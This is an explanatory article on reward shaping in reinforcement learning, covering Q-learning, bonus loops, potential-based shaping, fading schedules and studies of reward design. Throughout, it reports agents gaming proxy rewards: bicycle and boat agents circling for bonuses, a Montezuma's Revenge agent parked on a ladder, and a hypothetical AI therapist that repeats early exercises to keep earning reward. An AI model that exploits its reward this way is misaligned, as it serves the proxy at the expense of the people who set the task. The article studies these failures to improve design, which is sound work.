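# Shaping Rewards: Kept Separate from the True Objective or Folded into the Reward

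## What a shaping reward is and what it is meant to serve

Reward shaping gives a learning agent extra reward on the way to a goal, so that it learns faster than it would from the reward for the goal alone. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The name comes from psychology, where B. F. Skinner trained pigeons by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the act he wanted. A robot learning to carry a cup to a table might get a little reward for reaching towards the cup and a little more for lifting it, long before it has ever set the cup down in the right place.

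A reinforcement learner maximises whatever reward it gets. If hints and the reward for the true goal are added together, the agent maximises the sum, because nothing in the reward distinguishes one from the other. Whether the agent still behaves as the designer wanted depends on the size and form of the hints, and on where in the learning process the designer puts them.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

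The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a single number, the reward. Transition probabilities specify how likely each new state is, given the old state and the action. In chess, the position is the state, a legal move is an action, and the opponent's reply is part of the transition. Researchers call such a problem a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next.

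A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability it takes each one. Policies compete on the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, in which later rewards usually count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step adds 1 to the return, while the same reward forty steps from now adds 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016. At γ = 0.99, the distant reward still adds about 0.68. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and the agent is myopic.

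The action value Q is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a policy π afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | state s and action a at step t, then policy π]

The E denotes an average over random outcomes. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest value, assuming the best possible choices from then on. Only the ranking of the actions matters, so adding 5 to the value of every action available in a state doesn't change which one is best.

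Many algorithms learn estimates of Q and act on them. One of the simplest is Q-learning, which Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, set out along with its relatives. The agent starts with a table of guesses, and after each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has just reached, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the sum of r and the discounted value of the best next action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one, because otherwise it would never find out that a neglected action was better.

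### Rewards that come rarely and late

This kind of learning can be very slow when rewards are sparse and delayed, as in chess. In the usual formulation, which Knox and Stone (2010) describe in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a stalemate or any move that does not end the game. The reward is sparse because the agent seldom receives a reward that distinguishes good play from bad. It is also delayed, since a brilliant move and a blunder on move ten both receive 0 at the time.

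Under the correction rule, a win at the end of a game is slow to affect the entries for earlier moves. Suppose every entry in the table starts at zero and the agent wins its first game. Until the last move, each correction adds zero to zero, so the game changes only the entry for the winning move. If the agent reaches that final position again, the entry for the move before it can change, and in the next such game the one before that. The entry for a move forty moves from the end needs at least forty games through the same positions before it reflects the win. Practical algorithms do much better, since they spread a result over many earlier moves at once and generalise between similar positions. But they can only spread a result the agent has already had. A beginner that moves at random against a competent opponent loses practically every game, so good and bad moves alike lead to −1.

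A reward can also arrive at every step and still carry almost no information. In Mountain Car, the standard test problem Knox and Stone used in their experiments, a car at the bottom of a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb out. The reward is -1 at every step until the car reaches the top, so until it has got there once, the rewards don't distinguish good actions from bad ones.

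Extra signals can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to reach a reward. A lock with ten dials of four settings each has 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million. If the only reward is for opening the lock, random guessing needs about that many attempts on average. With dials that click at the right setting, it takes at most forty tries.

Designing a shaping reward takes a good deal of knowledge about the task. The dissertation *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) criticises earlier formulations of reward shaping because they either need outside knowledge of the task or fail where rewards are extremely sparse. A human trainer is one source of such knowledge. Knox and Stone call the task's own reward "flawless by definition", because together with the transitions it determines which behaviour is optimal, but they also call it poor in information. They consider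 a trainer's feedback flawed but rich in information. A person who understands the task can judge an action as soon as it is taken, with its long-term effects in view, but people also make mistakes, get bored and settle for low standards.

"Flawless by definition" is a claim about the task as written, which may not be the task the trainer had in mind. Much confusion about shaping comes from treating the two as the same.

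### Intent, task reward, shaping reward and training reward

An engineer training a self-driving car in a simulator wants it to bring its passengers to their destination promptly and comfortably, without harming or frightening anyone on the way. This is the trainer's intent, and nobody has written it down in full. According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), a full version would cover progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everybody outside the car. It would combine all of these into one number, with weights that differ between regions and manufacturers.

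The engineer writes something shorter. The car receives a reward of +100 for arriving and −100 for a collision, and either one ends the drive. This is the task reward, R, the written signal she treats as specifying the task.

Drives last minutes or hours, so this reward comes late, and early in training the car hardly ever arrives. The engineer reasons that good drivers do not weave about, so she adds a penalty of 2 for every lane change. She does not care about lane changes in themselves. The penalty is a shaping reward, F, an extra signal, positive or negative, meant only to speed up learning. The learning algorithm receives the sum R + F, called the training reward, which the agent maximises.

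Suppose somebody is walking unsteadily along the kerb, and the chance of a collision is 1% if the car stays in its lane and 0.2% if it moves over. Without discounting, staying is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98 under the task reward, and moving over is worth 99.6. Under the training reward, staying is still worth 98, but the penalty for changing lanes lowers the value of moving over to 97.6. A car that maximises the training reward will therefore stay in its lane, at five times the risk of a collision. These figures are invented, but Knox and colleagues found a lane-change penalty in a published reward function, and they point out that it would discourage a car from moving away from pedestrians who behave unpredictably.

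The task reward, R, also has a flaw. A car that passes within a few inches of a cyclist has hit nobody, so it still receives the full 100. Deleting the lane penalty would not change this, because the flaw is in R.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and judged that 13 included shaping in their reward functions, with another two arguable. The encouraged behaviours included staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking other vehicles and, in one case, steering straight at all times. The count rests on judgement, as they acknowledge, because a reviewer cannot always tell a shaping term from a task term when nobody has stated the true objective. Still, most of these papers departed from the advice of two standard textbooks, one on artificial intelligence and one on reinforcement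 learning, which advise designers to reward outcomes and leave the manner of achieving them out of the reward.

Their remedy is to define the task reward and the shaping reward separately and to report the return under each. A shaping reward can make learning visibly faster while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and a designer who watches only the combined score may never notice.

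The theoretical literature has long separated R from F. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, write the reward used for learning as R′ = R + F and ask when a policy that is optimal for R′ is also optimal for R. They proved that this always holds for one family of shaping rewards, built from differences in promise between one state and the next. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describes shaping as training an agent on R + F while evaluating it on R alone, but also notes that in many practical tasks the available reward is only an imperfect proxy for the intended objective. The question Ng and colleagues asked applies to the lane penalty but not to the cyclist.

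### Where an extra signal can enter

After learning, the behaviour that scores best by the agent's own measure may not be what the trainer wanted. Whether it is depends heavily on whether the extra signal was ever part of that measure, and the signal can be used without being part of it. Knox and Stone tested eight ways of combining a learned model of a trainer's feedback with the task reward, and only two changed the reward. The other six changed the agent's estimates, its inputs or its choice of actions.

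The table lists the main entry points. A signal is folded into the reward in the first row and stays separate from the task reward in the others.

| Entry point | What the designer does | What the agent then maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Adds F to R at every step | The return from R + F |
| Starting estimates | Fills in the action values with informed guesses before learning begins | The return from R |
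| Choice of actions | Lets the signal tip or override the agent's choice, and leaves the reward alone | The return from R |
| Separate model | Trains a model to predict the trainer's approval, and has the agent take the action with the highest prediction | Predicted approval of the next action; no task reward is necessary |

The last row is the design of TAMER, the source of Knox and Stone's feedback model. Their experiments also include examples of the other three. To set the starting estimates, they trained the action values to match the model's predictions on 100,000 random state-action pairs before ordinary learning began. To influence the choice of actions, one of their methods let the model pick the action with a probability that started at 1 and was multiplied by 0.98 after every episode, so that after a hundred episodes the model made about 13% of the choices. They also applied the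 same fading to a signal inside the training reward. The agent then maximises R + F at first and something closer and closer to R later, so a designer can start with a signal inside the objective the agent maximises and gradually remove it during training.

Other authors classify the methods differently and also use the word "shaping" differently. Bahrpeyma sorts methods by what they do to the task reward R. A method may add to R, replace it with a learned substitute, redistribute it over time, relabel the goal it refers to, or leave it unchanged and act elsewhere. Bahrpeyma counts only the first kind as reward shaping, and the standard theorems about optimal policies apply directly only to that kind. Najar and Chetouani, who write about human advice, use "shaping" for the whole process of incorporating advice into learning. They distinguish advice that acts on the reward function, the value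 function, the policy and the single decision. Readers therefore need to check which sense an author means before they assess a claim that shaping is safe or dangerous.

The right-hand column of the table describes what an agent is maximising, which doesn't guarantee how it will behave. An agent with bad starting estimates still tries to maximise the return from R. But if its estimate for the best action is far too low and it explores too little, it may never take that action often enough to correct the estimate.

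## Adding a bonus to the task reward, and how the best behaviour changes

The simplest form of reward shaping adds a bonus F to the task reward R, with no restriction on F, so the training reward is R′ = R + F. The designer picks a state or action that looks like progress, assigns it a number, and keeps this bonus in the reward throughout training.

### A loop that pays

Toryn Klassen used a small example in a 2016 talk on Ng and colleagues. A cyclist rides along four squares in a row, with a goal just beyond the fourth. Each move between squares, forward or back, gives a reward of −1, and the move from the fourth square into the goal gives 100. There is no discounting. Riding directly from the first square to the goal gives a return of 100 − 3 = 97, the highest possible from that start.

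Add a bonus b to each forward move between squares, and nothing to the moves back. A loop of one step forward and one step back then earns (b − 1) − 1 = b − 2. Klassen used b = 3, so each loop earns 1. Under R′, the direct ride is worth 106, but it is worth 116 with ten loops first and 1,106 with a thousand. Adding another loop before finishing always increases the return under R′, so the best policy under R′ never reaches the goal. Each loop lowers the return under R by 2.

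At b = 1.5, each loop has a net reward of −0.5, so the direct ride is still best. Forward moves still earn a little, which helps a beginner find the way. At b = 2, a loop's net reward is zero, and the cyclist has no reason to hurry. Any bonus below 2 is therefore harmless here, and the designer can work out that limit from the step penalty, without knowing how far away the goal is or the reward for reaching it.

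All of this protection comes from the step cost. If moves were free, a loop would earn b, and any positive bonus would keep the cyclist from the goal. Discounting can help too, because it shrinks the income from a loop that goes on for ever. At γ = 0.99 and b = 3, endless looping from the first square is worth about 51 and the direct ride about 103. At γ = 0.999, looping is worth about 501 and the ride about 106. The same bonus is harmless at one setting and ruinous at the other. (Charging the cyclist 3 for every move back, as potential-based shaping would, closes the loop at both.)

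Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it received the bonus on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and no penalty on the rest.

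In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recreated the bicycle problem on a 20 × 20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, and its only reward was for reaching the goal in the bottom right, until they added a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. They ran 100 episodes, each ending at the goal or after 10,000 steps, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The agent with the bonus got worse over time because it learned to collect bonuses in a loop instead of going to the goal. At their discount factor of 0.99, alternating right and left forever yields about 50 in bonuses, while the shortest route to the goal yields a little over 30, so only a large reward at the goal could have made up the difference.

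The same team also tried a plain bonus on the cart-pole task, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. This bonus, given for pushing towards the side the pole leans to, did much less damage. The aim in cart-pole is to keep going for as long as possible, so an agent that repeatedly collects bonuses is also doing the task. The bonus still changed the best behaviour, because an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would do the original task flawlessly but never earn the bonus.

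Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) describe a robot soccer player that is rewarded for scoring and also for getting the ball. The agent "vibrates", touching the ball over and over, and never tries to score. In Parr's variant of the bicycle problem, the rider receives a bonus for as long as it stays balanced. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, riding in circles can be the best policy. Scaling the rewards carefully could in principle fix both problems, but Parr calls this tricky in practice.

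### Paying for the means as if they were the end

The difficulty of scaling the bonus depends on the environment, and some environments leave almost no room for error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) constructs one such environment. The paper starts from the observation that people often value a state for what it leads to. For example, someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. An assistant that concludes they enjoy the taste has mistaken a means for an end.

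To make this exact, they write r for a reward function that captures what the human wants for its own sake. In the terms used here, r is a task reward that matches the trainer's intent perfectly. They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, and call the best achievable average r\*. The value of a state, V\*(s), is the total amount by which future rewards can be expected to exceed r\* if the agent starts in s and acts optimally. An unpleasant state on the way to something good has a low r and a high V\*. A proxy reward r̂, the one that the agent actually maximises, conflates reward with value if

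c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*

for some c > 0, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The constants c and k are there because rescaling a reward or shifting it everywhere by the same amount doesn't change which policies are best. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the agent is being paid purely for value.

Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal, and a large amount M at the terminal goal. In the common state, "move" takes the agent to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the instrumental goal, "move" always leads to the terminal goal, after which the agent returns to the common state. The agent can remain in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely by choosing "stay".

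With M = 20 and ε = 1/50, an agent that always moves waits 50 steps on average in the common state, then spends one step at each of the two goals. A full round takes 52 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.37 per step, and no policy does better. Now suppose the proxy agrees with r everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives 1 instead of −1.

| Policy | True average per step | Proxy average per step |
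|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the instrumental goal and stay there | −1 | 1 |

Staying at the instrumental goal is more than twice as good as the policy the human wants under the proxy, but it is the worst thing the agent can do under the true reward. The terminal goal gives twenty times as much reward per step as the instrumental one even under the proxy, but no policy can spend more than one step in 52 there.

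This proxy corresponds to a β of about 0.10. In the extended version of 2025, Marklund and colleagues derive the condition under which staying put becomes optimal, and with these numbers a β of about 0.07 is enough. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, the necessary β drops to about 0.002. Their Theorem 1 generalises this to any minimum degree of conflation, however slight. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal for the proxy has a true average of −1.

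A designer can write such a proxy by hand, for example by adding bonuses for intermediate steps. But Marklund and colleagues are more interested in rewards that a program learns from people's choices. In the usual method, a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The program then looks for rewards that explain the choices, on the assumption that people compare the total reward earned in each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the prospects at the end of a clip, so they compare the total reward plus the value of the final state.

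When two clips begin in the same state and last a single step, the reward of the shared first state cancels, and the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states reached. The program attributes that difference to reward. By Theorem 2, if there is unlimited data of this kind and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

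In the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 1/50, the learned reward would be about 18.3 at the instrumental goal and 19.6 at the terminal goal, counting the common state as zero. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 18.3 per step, while cycling through the three states earns an average of about 0.73 per step. By Theorem 3, the agent ends up with the worst possible policy for any M above about 1.02. Longer clips contain more reward, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect this mixture to cause severe misalignment too.

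The theorem about choices assumes that people judge a clip partly by where it leads, so it would not apply to somebody who scored only what happened inside the clip. The extreme result also needs one-step clips. Still, the assumption about how people judge is plausible, since it is hard to look at a climber halfway up a ladder without thinking about where the ladder goes.

The example is so sensitive because the environment has one state with high reward that the agent cannot visit often, and another with high value but below-average reward that it can visit as often as it likes. Marklund and colleagues find both features in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder to reach a key. In experiments by Ibarz and others in 2018, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game, and the agent would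 have received no further reward. A hand-written bonus had a similar effect in a boat race that Amodei and Clark described in 2016. The boat earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle through the same targets without completing the lap.

They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose reward is learned from comparisons between transcripts of real sessions. Treatment usually begins by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, and the learned reward may well be high for these early exercises. A cured patient leaves, and the AI then earns no more reward from them. The policy that maximises the learned reward could therefore be to repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

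Theorem 1 is narrower than these cases because it covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem about environments with the two features to future work. They also concede that their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of r and V\*. The theorem therefore shows that a small error can be disastrous, but not how often this happens. The Montezuma's Revenge case shows that the pattern occurs outside a constructed example.

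### How people write rewards

The available surveys suggest that designers often add bonuses and seldom check them. Knox and colleagues chose ten of the driving papers they reviewed for closer study, and corresponded with most of the researchers. Eight of the papers used shaped rewards, but none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the optimal policies. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of these, by Jaritz and others, reported that the car missed the best racing line because it kept to the centre of the track, as its reward encouraged it to do.

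Knox and colleagues then used the reward functions to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail for the calculation, and in seven of those the crash got the higher return. The researchers also calculated how many kilometres per collision a car would have to drive before each reward function gave driving a higher return than staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving became better once the crash rate fell to about 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk American teenager.

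Bonuses only partly explain those figures, since a collision penalty that is too small has the same effect. Also, one of the nine was written for a racing video game, where crashes injure no one. But the test can be done by hand, and it would have revealed the problem in seven published papers.

All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at what it did, adjusted the numbers and trained again. Knox and colleagues don't object to this when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, because that reward is part of the method for solving the task. When shaping is mixed into the true objective, each adjustment may also change the task. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats a judgement from earlier work that designers of driving systems still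 pay too little attention to the reward.

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested whether experts do better on an easier problem than driving. They first surveyed 24 practitioners, of whom 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again with a 10% chance on each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

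The participants had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when fed and 0 when hungry, regardless of thirst, was correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of the participants shaped their rewards, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy did not do the task in every layout of food and water.

One expert participant reasoned that being both hungry and thirsty was worst and being neither was best, and gave these states rewards of −1 and 1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, which is the same problem as in the three-state example. Most participants (83%) chose rewards this way, by ranking how good each state looked on its own. Only 30% mentioned at any point that rewards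 accumulate.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward that works well in one setting may do badly in another. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions for this task and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. The rankings under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. In the expert study, 22 participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had previously tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms.

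This is one toy task, and most of the 30 participants were students, including seven undergraduates. An hour is also a short time. On the other hand, the task was far simpler than anything people use reinforcement learning for, and participants could earn a bonus for a good result.

### How small is small enough

Plain bonuses take one line to write, require no model of the environment, and give the agent something to learn from on nearly every step. They can also work. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto searched for the best reward function in a version of Hungry Thirsty without a time limit, and the best one they found included a bonus for quenching thirst. A hungry agent's reward was 0.04 higher when it was not thirsty, while the reward for eating could be as high as 1. Defenders of plain bonuses can cite results like this to argue that the failures come from making the bonus too big.

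The loop example supports them, since any bonus below 2 is harmless there. The three-state example has a limit too. If the designer adds a bonus f at the instrumental goal, staying there earns f − 1 per step, and going round earns (19 + f)/52. Staying earns more only when f is greater than about 1.39, so below that the agent does what the human wants.

But the designer cannot work out this limit from the reward function alone, because it depends on ε, the chance of getting out of the common state. At ε = 1/5, a round takes only seven steps and the limit rises to about 4.3. A bonus of 2 is therefore safe at ε = 1/5 but produces the worst possible behaviour at ε = 1/50. To tell which case applies, the designer would need to know roughly how well the best policy can do, which is usually what she is training the agent to find out.

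If the designer sets the bonus at a share of the prize M, say a tenth, the bonus grows with the prize, but the limit on it may hardly grow at all. At M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, the bonus is 100 and the limit is about 2. A "slight" conflation is so harmful in Theorem 1 because, though small compared with M, it is far larger than what the agent can earn per step by doing the task properly. A bonus for the change in value, rather than the value itself, would avoid the problem, and potential-based shaping works on that principle.

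A designer can catch the worst cases by training the agent and watching what it does. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loops in the driving papers, and they suspect that trial and error had removed them. But testing only catches problems in the settings the designer tries. One of Booth and colleagues' participants submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, the best policy under this reward did the task correctly. When they were in opposite corners, the longer walk lowered the return from eating, and the best policy was to stay hungry.

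## Rewarding successive approximations and withdrawing the reward

The bonuses in the bicycle and driving examples stayed in the reward throughout training. When Skinner trained animals, he stopped rewarding each approximation once the animal had mastered it.

In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner explained how to teach a pigeon to peck at a spot in its cage. The trainer first gives the bird food whenever it turns slightly towards the spot from anywhere in the cage. Once the bird does this often, the trainer stops rewarding turns alone and gives food only when the bird moves a little towards the spot. Next, the trainer rewards positions closer and closer to the spot, then only a forward movement of the head, and finally only contact between beak and spot. A trainer who rewarded only the complete act might never get to give a reward, because a pigeon is not certain to peck the spot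 by chance.

A response that is no longer rewarded dies out, which psychologists call extinction. According to *Sequential learning in the form of shaping* (Krueger, 2011), extinction helps the trainer by removing the earlier approximations and by making the animal's behaviour more varied, which makes a closer approximation more likely.

Withdrawing the food for earlier steps also means that, by the end of Skinner's procedure, the bird can earn food only through the final behaviour. If the trainer kept feeding it for turning towards the spot, the bird could keep turning away and back to collect more food, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent rode in circles. The last criterion is the task reward R, and the earlier ones were shaping rewards that are no longer part of the training reward.

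### Staged training in robots and networks

Gullapalli and Barto brought the method to machine learning in 1992, using it to train a simulated robot arm to press keys on a calculator. According to Krueger, the training split the job into short steps, such as lifting the hand off the keypad and moving the fingertip towards the right key. The arm practised each step until it performed acceptably. Its neural network learned to press the correct one of three keys this way, but failed to learn without the steps, even after very long training.

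In their 1990s work on what they called robot shaping, Dorigo and Colombetti wrote a second program to train the robot. This program operates in the same environment as the robot and rewards it based on what it does. It can be as hard to write as a solution to the original task, although it doesn't have to control any motors and may have better sensors than the robot. Dorigo and Colombetti doubted that a human could react quickly and precisely enough to be the trainer, but Saksida and colleagues used a human trainer successfully in some of their robot experiments in 1997. With either kind of trainer, the robot's final objective is whatever the trainer still rewards when training ends.

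In 2008, Erez and Smart defined shaping much more broadly, as any path from simple tasks to harder ones that makes learning easier. This covers different procedures. One raises the criterion for reward and leaves the environment unchanged. In 1980, Eckerman and colleagues did this to teach pigeons to peck within a small area, starting with a larger one and gradually shrinking it. Another procedure changes the task. In 1985, Selfridge and colleagues had a program balance a light pole on a cart before a heavier one, and learning both took less time than learning the heavier one from scratch. In both cases, the agent ends up with the objective of the last stage, so that stage has to be the real task.

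Fading a bonus, by contrast, keeps the task and its reward in place from the start and shrinks only the extra signal. This also avoids two problems with changing the task. As *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) points out, the designer has to build several versions of the task, and the agent may then face conditions in the target environment that differ from those it trained in.

In *Flexible shaping*, Krueger and Dayan (2009) studied shaping in which a teacher splits a task into parts. In their test task, 12-AX, a neural network sees one symbol at a time and answers "left" or "right". After a 1, it must answer "right" to any X immediately after an A. After a 2, it must answer "right" to any Y immediately after a B. Every other symbol calls for "left". The network therefore has to remember the last digit for a long time and the last letter for one step.

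The network's training had seven stages. In the first four, it only had to remember the last digit, over stretches that grew from at most 12 symbols to at most 60. In the fifth, it had to answer "right" to whatever followed an A, and in the sixth, to whatever followed a B. The seventh stage was the full task.

Krueger reports that networks trained only on the full task needed 186 epochs on average, where an epoch is about 150 symbols. The shaped networks needed 39 epochs on the full task plus the equivalent of 74 for the earlier stages, or 113 in total. These averages exclude the roughly 5% of runs in each group that failed to learn a stage within 500 epochs. The advantage grew with the task's difficulty. With up to 80 symbols between digits, the unshaped networks took 715 epochs, while the shaped ones took fewer epochs than before, though each epoch was longer.

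Each part of the task had its own block of memory in the network, and the gain depended on switching off the older blocks until the final stage. When the researchers left every block on throughout, later stages overwrote what the network had learned in earlier ones, and the full task alone took 235 epochs, longer than with no shaping at all. The network learned from errors in its answers, not from rewards, so the experiment provides evidence about the order of tasks but little about bonuses.

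### How quickly a faded bonus becomes harmless

Suppose a designer fades a bonus F at Knox and Stone's rate, multiplying its weight by 0.98 after every episode. After n episodes, the agent is maximising the return from

R + 0.98ⁿF

The weight is about 0.13 after 100 episodes, 0.02 after 200 and 0.00004 after 500. If the weight were zero, the training reward would be R, so the agent's objective would be the same as without shaping.

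The weight doesn't always have to get that low. The cyclist's bonus of 3 becomes harmless once it falls below 2, which takes 21 episodes with this schedule. From then on, the best policy under the training reward is to ride directly to the goal, even though the two rewards still differ.

Other problems need much longer. In the three-state example with a prize of 1,000, the bonus was 100 and the limit about 2. If training runs in episodes and the bonus shrinks by 2% after each, it falls below the limit after 194 episodes. If training stops after 150, the bonus is still worth 4.8 even though its weight is under 5%, and the best policy under the training reward is still the worst one for the human.

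In some problems, this schedule never brings the bonus down to the limit. If moves carry no penalty and rewards aren't discounted, the cyclist's limit is zero. Repeatedly multiplying the bonus by 0.98 never makes it zero, so the designer must eventually switch it off.

Schedules that end at exactly zero avoid this. *PhysEDA* (2026), on machine learning for chip design, lowers the shaping weight from 1 to 0 along a cosine curve over 200 epochs. On a standard cosine curve, the weight would be about 0.85 after 50 epochs, 0.5 after 100 and 0.15 after 150. The curve keeps guidance strong while the agent is exploring and avoids the abrupt end of a straight-line schedule.

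The shaping term in *PhysEDA* is potential-based, so in theory its weight should not affect which policy is best. *PhysEDA* fades the term out anyway, because training is finite and a strong early signal can steer the agent towards layouts that score well on the shaping term but not in the simulator. The weight reaches zero only as the run ends, so the agent never trains for long on the simulator's reward alone, although the weight is below 3% for the last 20 epochs.

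*AtomicRL* (2026) gives another reason for fading. On long robot manipulation tasks, rewards for completed subtasks worked better than denser rewards for progress along the way, at least with one of the two training algorithms it compares. The paper's explanation is that dense rewards help while the robot rarely succeeds, but later may dilute the signal from final success and draw the robot towards local gains. It therefore reduces their weight linearly. On this account, a bonus can slow learning late in training even if it leaves the best policy unchanged.

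### When to withdraw the reward

If a trainer raises the criterion too quickly, the animal stops earning rewards and may lose the behaviour it has learned so far. If the trainer never raises it, the reward is just a plain bonus. Krueger describes two rules that animal trainers have used. The first sets an absolute standard for each stage, which demands good approximations but may leave the animal unrewarded for long periods. The second rewards a fixed share of attempts, such as the best 10%, however poor they are. The animal then keeps getting food, but it would get just as much if it stopped improving. At some point the trainer has to replace the relative standard with an absolute one, because a relative standard doesn't define a final task.

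In 1989, Midgley and colleagues combined the two in a program that taught rats to push a ball into a hole. The program set absolute standards, returned to an easier one when the rat earned rewards too rarely, and let a rat that was ahead skip stages. It was as efficient as a human trainer.

Recent robot systems use similar rules. *EaDex* (2026) trains a pair of robot hands with extra rewards for imitating human demonstrations. It reduces these rewards only when the hands earn enough of a separate reward for contact, enough time has passed since training began and since the last reduction, and episodes last long enough on average to suggest stable behaviour. The contact reward stays in place, so the final objective still includes an extra reward. *LaGEA* (2025) gives a robot dense rewards from a model that interprets images and language, applies them only to failures, and lowers their weight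 as the robot succeeds more often.

Reducing the bonus as the agent's success rate rises, rather than on a fixed schedule, avoids withdrawing help before the agent has learned anything. But this can fail when the bonus itself keeps the agent from succeeding. If an agent learning to ride a bicycle circles to collect bonuses and never reaches the goal, its success rate stays at zero and the bonus is never reduced. A fixed schedule would eventually remove the bonus and end the loop. The designer can also measure how the bonus affects the task reward and adjust its weight accordingly, but this requires a second learning process.

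Some staged rewards never disappear. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) divides the job of picking up and placing an object into seven stages. After each episode, its method strengthens the rewards for the stage the robot ended in and weakens the others. The weights never fall to zero, so a robot that has mastered the whole job still earns something for the earlier stages. As with any small bonus, whether this matters depends on how much the robot can earn from it.

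The change can also go in the opposite direction. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), a robot first learns from a basic reward and the designer later adds the rest, so training ends with the fuller reward. The paper compares sudden and gradual changes because a sudden one can shift the action values enough to make the policy unstable, while a very slow one may waste computation.

### What can outlast the bonus

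After a bonus has gone completely, the agent still has the behaviour and estimates it acquired while receiving it. In 1991, Stokes and Balsam trained two groups of rats to press a lever, guiding one group to it with rewards for rearing up and the other with rewards for nosing. Krueger recounts that the first group went on rearing while pressing the lever, and that differences of this kind persisted even after long practice at the final task. If rearing did not reduce the food a rat received, the rat had no reason to stop under the final criterion. Withdrawing a reward removes the incentive for a habit, but the habit may survive if it does not affect the task reward.

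Something similar happened in the 12-AX networks. Krueger left two of the nine possible letter pairs out of training, then tested the trained networks on them. When the omitted pairs were BZ and CY, the shaped networks got BZ wrong 2.5% of the time, and the unshaped ones never did. On CY, the shaped networks were wrong 3.4% of the time and the unshaped ones 11.4%. Krueger attributes this to the early stages of shaping, which made A and B prominent in the shaped networks and led them to rely more on the first letter of a pair. The shaped networks made fewer errors overall, so the lasting effect of shaping was mostly good here. But both groups had met the same standard on the training task, which did not reveal the difference.

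Shaping can also fail in animals in a way that has no obvious counterpart in Q-learning. Marian and Keller Breland tried to teach a raccoon to put a coin in a piggy bank for food, but the raccoon got worse at the task as the stages progressed. It played with the coin instead of letting go. The Brelands suggested that the raccoon had come to associate the coin directly with food and was treating it like food.

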